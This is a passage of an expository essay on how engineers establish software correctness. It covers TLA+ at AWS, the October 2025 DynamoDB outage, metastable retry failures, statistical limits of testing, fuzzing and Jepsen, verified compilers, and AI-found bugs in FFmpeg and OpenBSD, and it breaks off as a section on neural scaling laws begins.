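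AWS engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code correctly implements the design they have checked. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know." Klein and colleagues proved this for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, but AWS knew of no tool that could do so for systems as large as its own. The evidence for TLA+ also comes from the people who introduced it at AWS, and they did not compare it with spending the same amount of time on other methods. Still, several of the bugs it found were in designs that had already been checked with those methods. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, Brooker and Desai (2025) report that AWS still uses TLA+, alongside a newer language called P, which is based on state machines.

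### The outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an ordering error started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the error to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. That automation is separate from the replication mechanism that Rath had modelled.

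A component called the Planner monitors the load balancers, which share out incoming requests. It regularly issues a new plan that lists the load balancers to use and the weight to give each one. Another component, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Three copies run independently in different locations so that updates continue if one fails. Each Enactor takes the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the plan in force, and applies it to each DNS name in turn. It then deletes any plans much older than the one it has just applied.

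The outage began with the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, started to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile issued many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every name.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional name and replaced the newer plan there with its own. Its check had given the right answer at the time, but the answer was now out of date.
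5. The faster Enactor began its clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

The deletion removed every address for the regional name, and at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time new connections to DynamoDB began to fail. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They had restored all the DNS information by 2.25 a.m.

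A model of this design could have shown the race between the two Enactors. A model checker tries every order of steps, so it doesn't need an estimate of how likely a long delay is. The property to check is simply that no Enactor deletes a plan that is in use, and the failing sequence is much shorter than the 35 steps of the earlier DynamoDB bug. The model would have to include the clean-up, because without it the checker could show only that an old plan can replace a newer one. An engineer might dismiss that result because the next plan would correct the error. Engineers could also use a model that includes the clean-up to test a repair, such as making the comparison and the update one indivisible step for each name.

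AWS did not say in its summary whether anyone had modelled this automation beforehand, but outsiders did so afterwards. Younas (2025) used the published summary and a few assumptions to study a simplified version of the race with the model checker Spin, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on his model. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. He knew which component to model and what had gone wrong in it, whereas a designer would have had to choose this automation from among many components. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* also describes modelling done after a failure, in this case a 28-day outage at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

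The DNS fault lasted just over two and a half hours, but its effects went on much longer. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses the DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to manage its physical servers. The DWFM holds a lease on each server and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep it. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually ran out. EC2 cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease, but virtual machines already running were unaffected.

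When DynamoDB came back, the DWFM tried to renew its leases on a very large number of servers. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and the DWFM queued more work to retry them. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4.14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the DWFM's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5.28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered, every server had a lease again. A backlog then built up in the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. As a result, some working load balancers failed health checks, and EC2 did not fully recover until 1.50 p.m.

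A model that tracked only the order of events would not have predicted the collapse. It could show that an attempt to renew a lease might repeatedly time out and return to the queue, but that is possible in almost any system with timeouts. Whether it happens in practice depends on the number of servers, how long each attempt takes and how long the timeout is. AWS's plans reflect this difference. It said it would fix the race in the DNS automation, but for the DWFM it planned a new set of tests of recovery at scale.

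### How retries keep a server overloaded

Newcombe and colleagues at AWS had described this gap ten years earlier, in 2015, as a limit of formal specification. They could find errors of logic with TLA+, but they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict what they called "sustained emergent performance degradation". In their example, a server pauses briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra requests slow the server further. The server still answers every request eventually, so it satisfies the liveness property even though customers find it unusable. An engineer could specify a maximum response time instead, but a strict limit would be unrealistic because AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee their timing.

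Engineers now call a failure metastable when a temporary disturbance starts it and the system's own feedback keeps it going after the disturbance ends. The DWFM's collapse fits this definition. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), by Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, most of them at AWS, analyses an example small enough to work through by hand.

Clients send a server 9.5 requests per second on average, and the server can handle 10. If a client gets no answer within 9 seconds, it resends the request, up to three times. Without retries, standard queueing theory gives an average response time of 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 seconds, and about one request in ninety takes longer than 9 seconds.

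Now suppose that a burst of traffic leaves 90 requests in the queue. The server needs 90/10 = 9 seconds to work through them, so the client that sends the next request is likely to give up at about the time the server reaches that request. The client then sends a second copy. The first copy is still in the queue, so the server does the work twice, and its answer to the first comes too late to be useful.

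A small share of timeouts is enough to overload the server. If a fraction p of attempts time out, each request leads on average to 1 + p + p² + p³ attempts. When p is 0.05, this is about 1.053, so the server receives 9.5 × 1.053 ≈ 10 attempts per second, which is all it can handle. Handling times vary, so roughly 5 per cent of new arrivals will time out when the queue holds only about 75 requests. Past that point, a longer queue causes more timeouts, which cause more retries, which make the queue longer still. Alvaro and colleagues put the turning point at a queue of about 65, 75, 90 or 100, depending on the calculation, so it is more a range than a sharp threshold.

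In their simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, which filled the queue. The rate then returned to 9.5 per second, which the server had handled before the burst. After another 600 seconds the queue was still full, and the server was doing almost no useful work. When they ran the simulation again and limited arrivals to 8 per second after the burst, the queue drained quickly.

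### Predicting how long recovery will take

Simulating every combination of settings would take too long, so Alvaro and colleagues also built a simpler model, a continuous-time Markov chain. Its state consists of u, the number of requests in the queue or being handled, and v, the number waiting to be retried, which they call the orbit. The chain moves at random between neighbouring states, at rates that depend only on the current u and v.

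Let λ be the arrival rate, μ the rate at which the server handles requests, τ the timeout, and r the probability that a request joining the queue will time out, which rises with u. With three retries, the possible moves are:

| Event | Change in u | Change in v | Rate per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new request arrives and will get an answer in time | +1 | 0 | λ(1 − r) |
| A new request arrives and will time out | +1 | +1 | λr |
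| The server finishes a request | −1 | 0 | μ |
| A client retries and will get an answer in time | +1 | −1 | (3/4)(v/τ)(1 − r) |
| A client retries and will time out again | +1 | 0 | (3/4)(v/τ)r |
| A client gives up | 0 | −1 | (1/4)(v/τ) |

Adding up the changes in u shows that the queue grows at an average rate of λ + 3v/(4τ) − μ, unless it is empty or full. In the example this is 9.5 + v/12 − 10, so the queue tends to grow when more than six requests are waiting to be retried and to shrink when fewer are. If arrivals drop to 8 per second, the queue tends to grow only when v exceeds 24. The orbit in the model holds at most 20 requests, so the queue then tends to shrink whatever the value of v. With a larger orbit, arrivals might have to drop further.

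Without retries, the state is just u, and the queue tends to shrink if λ is less than μ and to grow if λ is greater, whatever its length. With retries, the queue can shrink in some states and grow in others for the same λ and μ, which makes a metastable failure possible. Alvaro and colleagues draw an arrow at each point (u, v) to show which way the system tends to move. The drawing takes milliseconds to produce and lets an engineer see which settings are dangerous.

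The chain replaces individual requests with averages, and at first its predictions did not match the simulation. Alvaro and colleagues therefore ran the simulation 100 times from an empty queue and 100 times from a full one, and searched for values of λ and τ that made the chain follow the average of these runs. The best values were λ = 9.43 requests per second and τ = 10.54 seconds, while the true values were 9.5 and 9. These adjustments compensate for what the chain leaves out, and with them it followed the simulation closely. The predictions therefore depend on simulated runs as well as on analysis of the design.

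The chain can also predict how long the system will take to recover. Let h(s) be the expected time to get from state s to a normal queue. If the queue is already normal, h(s) is zero. Otherwise, h(s) is the average time the chain spends in s plus the average of h over the states that can come next, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one equation for each state, and a computer can solve them together. If the queue has room for 100 requests and the orbit has room for 20, there are 2,121 states and as many equations.

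At 9.5 arrivals per second, the predicted recovery time from a full queue rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. At 8 per second, it stays low. A longer queue turns fewer requests away, but it also lets requests wait until their clients have given up. Alvaro and colleagues proved that the chain always eventually leaves the overloaded states, so a metastable failure in this model is not permanent, though it can last intolerably long.

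They also modelled two servers in a row, based loosely on an industrial service. The first received 0.5 requests per second and passed them to the second, which could handle 2.8 per second. They calculated that the chain would take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour from an arbitrary starting state, although capacity seemed ample and the drawing of arrows suggested at first glance that the system was stable.

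Alvaro and colleagues checked the chain against their simulation but not against a live service, so the four months is a warning about a design rather than a forecast for a particular system. They say that models with three servers or fewer have reproduced many problems at a large cloud company, within hours instead of weeks. They still use simulation and load tests to confirm the results. For systems that answer requests and whose rates engineers can measure, such models partly fill the gap that Newcombe and colleagues described.

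### Components that destabilise one another

The Markov chain is good at showing when a retry storm will persist, but someone has to suspect retries before building it. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to a common cause, in which each component's attempts to restore its own normal state disturb the others.

They give each component a potential, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. The component's own actions must never increase the potential. For a server that can handle s requests per step and has Q in its queue, the potential is max(0, Q − s), the work left over after one step. For the software that sends and resends clients' requests, the potential is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. Either component will reduce its potential to zero if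 its neighbours behave well.

Resending and queueing can interact badly. Each resent request adds to the server's queue, and if the queue is full of repeats of requests the server has already answered, answering them again does not reduce the number of unanswered requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of loop a metastable fault.

They prove that metastable failures cannot occur without such a loop, provided that every component can settle once the neighbours that affect it have settled. If there is no loop, at least one component has no neighbour that can keep it from settling, so its potential falls to zero and stays there. It then no longer keeps any other component from settling. The remaining components contain no loop either, so another one settles, and this repeats until all have settled. An engineer can therefore rule out metastable failures by examining components in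 pairs and checking that the disturbances between them do not form a loop.

However, a loop does not always lead to a failure. In one simulation of retries, the server could handle 35 requests per step, 30 new ones arrived each step, and clients tried again every four steps. The same system recovered from a mild surge, but after a more severe one its backlog grew without limit. The outcome also depends on the order in which the server handles requests. If it keeps new requests in a separate queue and handles them before repeats, clients get their answers and stop resending, so the server does not need to turn traffic away.

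Metastable failures can also take forms other than a full queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of worker machines active. Active workers sent it regular signals. When a worker's signals stopped, the manager put it to sleep and began waking an idle one. After several workers crashed, the rest became so busy that they stopped sending signals, and the manager put them to sleep. Sleeping took effect at once but waking took time, so the workers still active had even more to do and stopped sending signals too. When the replacements woke up, they were soon overloaded as well. The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

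Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new cluster manager and proved that it settles. It delays each sleep command for longer than the time a worker takes to wake up plus T, the period of silence after which the manager assumes that a worker has failed. The proof starts from any state that the crashes might leave behind, and has three parts:

- Any two workers that are waking up will be ready within T of each other, so all pending wake-ups take effect before a delayed sleep command does.
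- The number of workers that the manager counts as active, waking up or silent with no replacement available always equals the required minimum. A worker leaves this count only when another joins it, so enough workers are always on their way.
- Once the minimum number are active, none of them is overloaded. They all send their signals, and the manager stops issuing sleep commands.

The redesign does not rely on knowing why workers fall silent, so engineers could have made it before the incident. This is an advantage of proving that a system recovers from a given disturbance instead of hunting for individual faults. But the proof assumes that the disturbance ends and every crashed machine recovers, that commands arrive reliably, and that engineers have measured how long waking takes. It also assumes that overload disappears as soon as enough workers are active, although real machines might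 still have a backlog to clear. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved their result for a model of the cluster manager, not for the platform's own code. Someone also has to find a suitable potential for each component, and the paper leaves open whether one always exists.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to Markov chains on the grounds that systems in a metastable failure have memory. Two queues may contain the same numbers of new and repeated requests, but the server will do useful work sooner if the new ones are at the front. A chain that only counts requests treats the two queues as the same state. Alvaro and colleagues' calibration can correct for this on average, but not in each case. However, their chain predicts how long recovery will take, while the proof for the cluster manager shows only that the manager will eventually recover.

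Both methods can miss an interaction that nobody has modelled. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an incident that began when an air conditioner failed. A server overheated, and software that controlled its temperature put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it overheating. This feedback loop depended on the room's temperature, which designers of server software seldom model.

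## How testing stands in for analysis in conventional software

Engineers mostly have to run the system to learn about interactions that nobody has modelled. A test shows directly what the system did once, on one input, under one set of conditions. A passed test supports conclusions about untested inputs only to the extent that further assumptions are sound.

### Why a few runs can stand for many

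A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Programmers test a handful of them because the code treats most inputs alike. If a ticket program charges half price for people under 16 and full price for everyone else, tests with ages 10, 15, 16 and 40 cover both paths through the code and the boundary between them.

Two inputs can still follow the same path and give different results. A line that divides by (age − 37) runs for every passenger and fails only for those aged 37. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) connects this with a general difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds under ten tonnes will hold under nine, but software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. With software, engineers often can't identify a stress to increase during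 testing to leave a margin of safety.

Testers who want to know how often a system will fail also need inputs in roughly the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The Linux developers who tested one application at a time had this problem, since one of the scheduler's bugs appeared only when a mix of programs was running.

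Testers also usually assume that a fault will recur under the same input. If it might not, a programmer who tries to repair the fault and reruns the test cannot tell whether the repair worked or the threads happened to run in an order that didn't trigger the fault.

Finally, the system in use has to be the one that passed the tests. Every repair changes the system and may introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence after a repair except another long period without failures. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because further repairs are as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

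### How much a clean record supports

Suppose that each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p, and that the tester recognises every failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05. *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence* (2026) gives this value as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the true probability were higher than this bound, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns of n runs would show no failures.

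By this formula, 29 runs without a failure are enough to support a failure probability of at most 0.1, but a limit of 0.001 requires 2,995. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses these figures to argue that assessors should set the tolerable failure rate before testing.

The formula doesn't hold if its conditions aren't met. If the tester's checks miss half of all failures, for example, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Dependence between runs can be a bigger problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses a cautious assessor who has little other evidence and allows for the possibility that the runs are correlated. Beyond some point, further successes lower that assessor's confidence, because a very long unbroken series of successes is also what one would expect if each run tended to repeat the result of the one before, in which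 case the later runs add little information.

For a system that runs continuously, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Aviation rules commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 340 years. The requirement is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

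Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether other statistical methods could avoid such long tests. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

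Butler and Finelli considered a shortcut called a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement that programmers see as they remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the trend fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale. By extending the line, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. At ten inputs per second, the expected wait for the 23rd bug to appear was 340,000 years.

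The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence at this level. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then hundreds of times more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, yet a test lasting a hundred years would probably not produce one.

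Experiments on less reliable programs give reason to doubt that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence allows. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, that is evidence that the input is hard and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

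Littlewood and Strigini also describe how debugging improves reliability less and less as it goes on. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that removing a hundred such faults would prevent only one failure every 50 years. A team can therefore fix many bugs without making the system noticeably more reliable.

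### Starting from more than the test record

These arguments concern what a test record can show by itself. An assessor usually knows more, such as who wrote the software, how they checked it and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics combines prior beliefs based on this knowledge with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini use a standard family of prior beliefs with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more failure-free hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ. They take this probability to be t₀/(t₀ + t) for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge. After 1,000 failure-free hours, such an observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. If a is 1, b has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free running. In that case, someone who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure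 and wants even odds on a million more must start with prior beliefs equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test itself contributes almost nothing.

A good development record does not justify beliefs that strong. If a company's methods have met the target on n products out of n, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even if it is similar to the earlier ones.

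A more promising use of prior evidence is to ask whether the software has any faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and they consider only programs simple enough for this to be possible. Let q be the assessor's initial probability that the program is perfect, and let x be its probability of failing on each demand if it is not. After k demands without a failure, the probability of handling the next m correctly is

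[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ].

Nobody knows x, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability of future success. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) developed this approach in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If q is 0.9, then after a large number of demands without failure, the probability of handling the same number again is at least 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the ignorant observer. The probability is at least 93 per cent for ten times as many further demands, and at least 90 per cent for any number. Nearly all of this assurance comes from the initial value of q. A single observed failure rules out perfection, and in the worst case the probability of future success then falls to zero.

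*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the choice of prior can matter. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor specifies only how much of that prior probability lies in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst case consistent with those amounts, one version of the calculation requires 46,861. Salako and Muhammad conclude that it is still often infeasible to demonstrate very high reliability unless an assessor can justify prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

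A proof is an obvious reason for a high q. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. They also warned that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. The seL4 proof has since gone well beyond what they thought possible, though it relies on a list of assumptions, which supports their warning. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor has little basis for choosing a q of 0.9 over 0.99.

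Proof can also cover part of the input space and leave the rest to testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a safety monitor that usually receives small numbers. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43 per cent of those expected. For these, a solver (a program that settles logical formulas) proves with one query that the monitor always takes the same path and returns the right answer. The remaining inputs involve arithmetic that the solver cannot handle, so the tool samples only from them. Ordinary sampling would reach them about once in 175 tries. In experiments on programs whose failures were rare and concentrated, the combined method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. The engineer still has to know how often each input occurs in use.

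Faster computers have also made long tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that simulated testing could be very extensive, but argued that the main doubts would then be about the test equipment and the method of recognising failures. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How much an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

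### Methods for finding faults

Most testing is meant to find faults rather than measure a failure rate, so testers choose inputs that are more likely to cause failures than those in ordinary use. The 3/n bound does not apply to such tests, but they can find faults in hours that representative inputs would not reveal in years. They all need an oracle, a way of deciding whether the system behaved correctly.

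| Method | What goes in | What counts as a failure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Random changes to earlier inputs, favouring those that reach new code | A crash, a memory error or a wrong answer according to some oracle | Rare values in code it has already reached |
| Property-based testing | Random inputs that follow a programmer's rules | A stated property that does not hold | Properties nobody stated, and inputs outside the rules |
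| Fault injection | Ordinary work, with deliberate failures of machines, disks or connections | Errors, lost service or a departure from the specification | Combinations of failures that nobody tried |
| Jepsen's consistency tests | Many clients' simultaneous operations on a real database, often with injected faults | A record of results that the database's guarantees forbid | Anomalies that did not occur during the run |
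| Deterministic simulation testing | The system's code, with simulated time, scheduling and messages | A failed check, which the tester can replay exactly | Faults in whatever the simulator replaces, and orderings it did not try |

A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and alters them at random. It records which parts of the code each altered input reaches and keeps the ones that reach something new to alter further. This lets it get through a series of conditions that purely random inputs would almost never satisfy together. Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes. When Amazon's engineers built a version of the Aurora database that splits data across machines, they generated large numbers of random tables and queries and compared the results with those from the version that does not split its data. Brooker and Desai describe this comparison as one of several oracles for the project.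 The comparison would not detect a mistake common to both versions.

Property-based testing does not need a second program. A programmer states something that should be true of every input, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and a tool looks for counterexamples. The team behind ShardStore, a storage component of S3, combined this with coverage-guided fuzzing and simulated hardware failures. Their tools also automatically made each counterexample smaller so that a programmer could see what had gone wrong.

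Fault injection tests the code that runs when something else has failed. This code is more complicated than the normal path and runs much less often, so ordinary use tests it little. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems by Yuan and colleagues, in which 92 per cent of catastrophic failures began with the mishandling of a non-fatal error. Amazon's retail business ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai advise comparing the system's behaviour with a formal specification during and after each fault, because a person looking at graphs and error logs will miss violations that produce no visible error.

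### Checking a database's promises

Jepsen, a testing project founded by Kyle Kingsbury, checks whether databases meet their stated guarantees about what simultaneous users will see. Its 2025 report *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4* covers the form of Amazon's managed PostgreSQL database that keeps copies in several data centres. Users could read from a copy as well as from the main server. The strongest guarantee available across all of them was snapshot isolation, under which each transaction (a group of reads and writes treated as a unit) reads the data as it stood at one moment.

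The test clients added distinct numbers to lists and read the lists back. Because a list preserves the order of additions, a checker called Elle could work out which transactions must have come before others. A contradiction appears as a loop in this order. Suppose transaction T₁ changes one list and T₂ changes another. Reader A sees the change from T₁ but not the one from T₂, so A's snapshot must come after T₁ and before T₂. Reader B sees the change from T₂ but not the one from T₁, so T₂ must come before T₁, and no single order fits both readers.

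Jepsen found this anomaly, known as a long fork, in every version it tested, from 13.15 to 17.4. The machines were healthy, and Jepsen had not injected any faults. The main server could make transactions visible in a different order from the order in its log. The copies followed the log, so someone reading from the main server and someone reading from a copy could see two transactions in opposite orders. Each server's behaviour was reasonable on its own, and an application that used only the main server would never have encountered the problem.

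One such record is enough to refute the guarantee. A clean record would have been much weaker evidence, because the anomaly depends on timing and might not have occurred. Testers on a real cluster cannot control the timing closely and may be unable to reproduce a failure they have seen.

Deterministic simulation testing deals with both difficulties. As Brooker and Desai explain, engineers run the whole distributed system on a single-threaded simulator that controls thread scheduling, time and the order of messages. If a run fails, a developer can reproduce the failure exactly by repeating the same choices, then repair the code and replay the same ordering. Developers can also write a test for a specific situation, such as one machine failing halfway through a protocol, or let the simulator try random orderings or, if the test is small enough, all of them.

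The simulation runs the actual code, whereas a TLA+ model describes only the design. But the simulation replaces the network, the clock and often the disks with simulated ones, and a real disk may fail in a way that the simulated one does not. This method can find faults like the race condition that started the AWS outage of October 2025.

### How Amazon combines the methods

Fifteen years before Brooker and Desai wrote, AWS relied mainly on tests of small units of code, often with stand-ins for the components around them. Its engineers now use formal specifications for testing as well as for checking designs. Since 2023 they have had PObserve, a tool that checks whether the events logged during tests or by live services match behaviour allowed by a specification written in P. This partly answers a question that Newcombe and colleagues had to leave open, whether the code implements the design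 they had verified with a model checker. PObserve checks only the runs in the logs, so it tests the code against the design but does not prove that the code implements it.

AWS reserves full proof for a few components where a fault would be especially serious. One is Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and proved several security properties of it. Customers use a separate Rust implementation, which the developers test by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the answers. The proof makes the Dafny version a reliable reference for these tests, but confidence that the Rust version matches it still depends on the choice of test inputs.

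Another is Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. A customer's software communicates with simulated disks and network cards, and a mistake in the code that simulates them could let that software interfere with the host machine. The developers used a tool that reasons about Rust code to prove that key properties of this code hold whatever the customer's software does. Testing is poorly suited to this problem because an attacker will look for inputs that the testers did not think of.

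Brooker and Desai, who work for AWS, don't report how many faults each method finds or what it costs, so their account can't show which combination is best. It does show that AWS, which has perhaps the most experience with these methods of any company, has not replaced one with another. They add that many experienced engineers who join AWS are still unfamiliar with deterministic simulation.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

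Compilers allow a fairer comparison of testing and proof, because researchers have run the same tests on ordinary compilers and a largely verified one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program performs calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. Csmith avoids constructions whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so the checksum should be the same whichever compiler is used. If one compiler's result differs from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug.

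Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently produced wrong code. The random programs exercised little code in GCC and LLVM that the compilers' own test suites had missed. Many of the faults were therefore in code that earlier tests had run without triggering them, so the assumption about inputs on the same path fails in practice.

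CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in it too, but only in the parts that the proof did not cover. Six were in the front end, which reads the C text and works out the types of values. In one, the compiler treated a comparison between signed numbers as unsigned, so −1 no longer counted as less than or equal to 1. In response, the developers extended the proof to cover type conversions of this kind.

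Another problem came from the formal description of the target processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a number used in some instructions. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for the real one. The developers had expected the assembler, a separate program that turns the instructions into their final binary form, to reject such numbers.

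Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, where the other compilers had many of their optimisation bugs. By early 2011 they had used about six processor-years to test CompCert, and the version then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. Csmith generates only certain kinds of program, so the tests alone would not be strong evidence that CompCert is correct. They are persuasive together with the proof, because the same tests quickly found wrong-code errors in every other compiler. The tests also exposed gaps in the proof's coverage that its authors had not noticed.

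### Old faults in heavily tested code

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which describes security faults that one of its language models had found. Two of these faults had remained for decades, or nearly that long, in software with a reputation for careful checking. The model read the source code, guessed where a fault might be and ran the program to confirm it.

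FFmpeg is a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed for years. In the H.264 video format, a frame is divided into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and initially fills it with the value 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is number 65,535. The program then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block in the same slice and writes outside its memory. The marker was mistakenly chosen in 2003, and a code change in 2010 made the mistake exploitable, so the vulnerability was 16 years old.

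Anthropic reported in its announcement of *Project Glasswing*, a programme to find and repair such faults, that automated tests had run the relevant line five million times without detecting the problem. If those runs had been independent samples of real use, the 3/n rule would have put the failure probability below about one in 1.7 million. That could well be true of ordinary videos, but it offers no protection against an attacker, who can choose the one slice count that causes the failure. A coverage-guided fuzzer also gains no new coverage by adding slices, because a frame with more slices runs the same code until the count reaches the limit.

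The other fault was 27 years old and lay in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. It was in the handling of messages that one computer sends another to report which parts of a transmission have arrived. The faulty step could be reached only if a position number was both below one point in the data and above a later one. This seemingly impossible condition could be met because the positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD compared them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. A number about 2³¹ away from the expected range satisfied both comparisons. Anyone who could connect to the machine could use this to crash it.

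Anthropic was describing its own product and chose which findings to publish, so these cases are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds or how many faults it overlooks. The evidence for the two faults doesn't depend on Anthropic's account, since the developers of both projects accepted and repaired them. Anyone who asked what would happen at the limits of a 16-bit or 32-bit number could have seen both faults in the source code.

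## Predicting a neural network's loss before training

Developers can forecast a neural network's final loss before training it, sometimes to within 1 per cent. They can't read the network for faults, as someone could read the FFmpeg or OpenBSD source code, because its weights don't exist yet. Instead, they train a series of small networks by the same recipe, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and extend it to a network that needs hundreds or thousands of times as much computation.

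### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. Trying several sizes at full scale would cost too much, so they trained more than 400 smaller models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (nearly all of them weights), and the training runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted the formula

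L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

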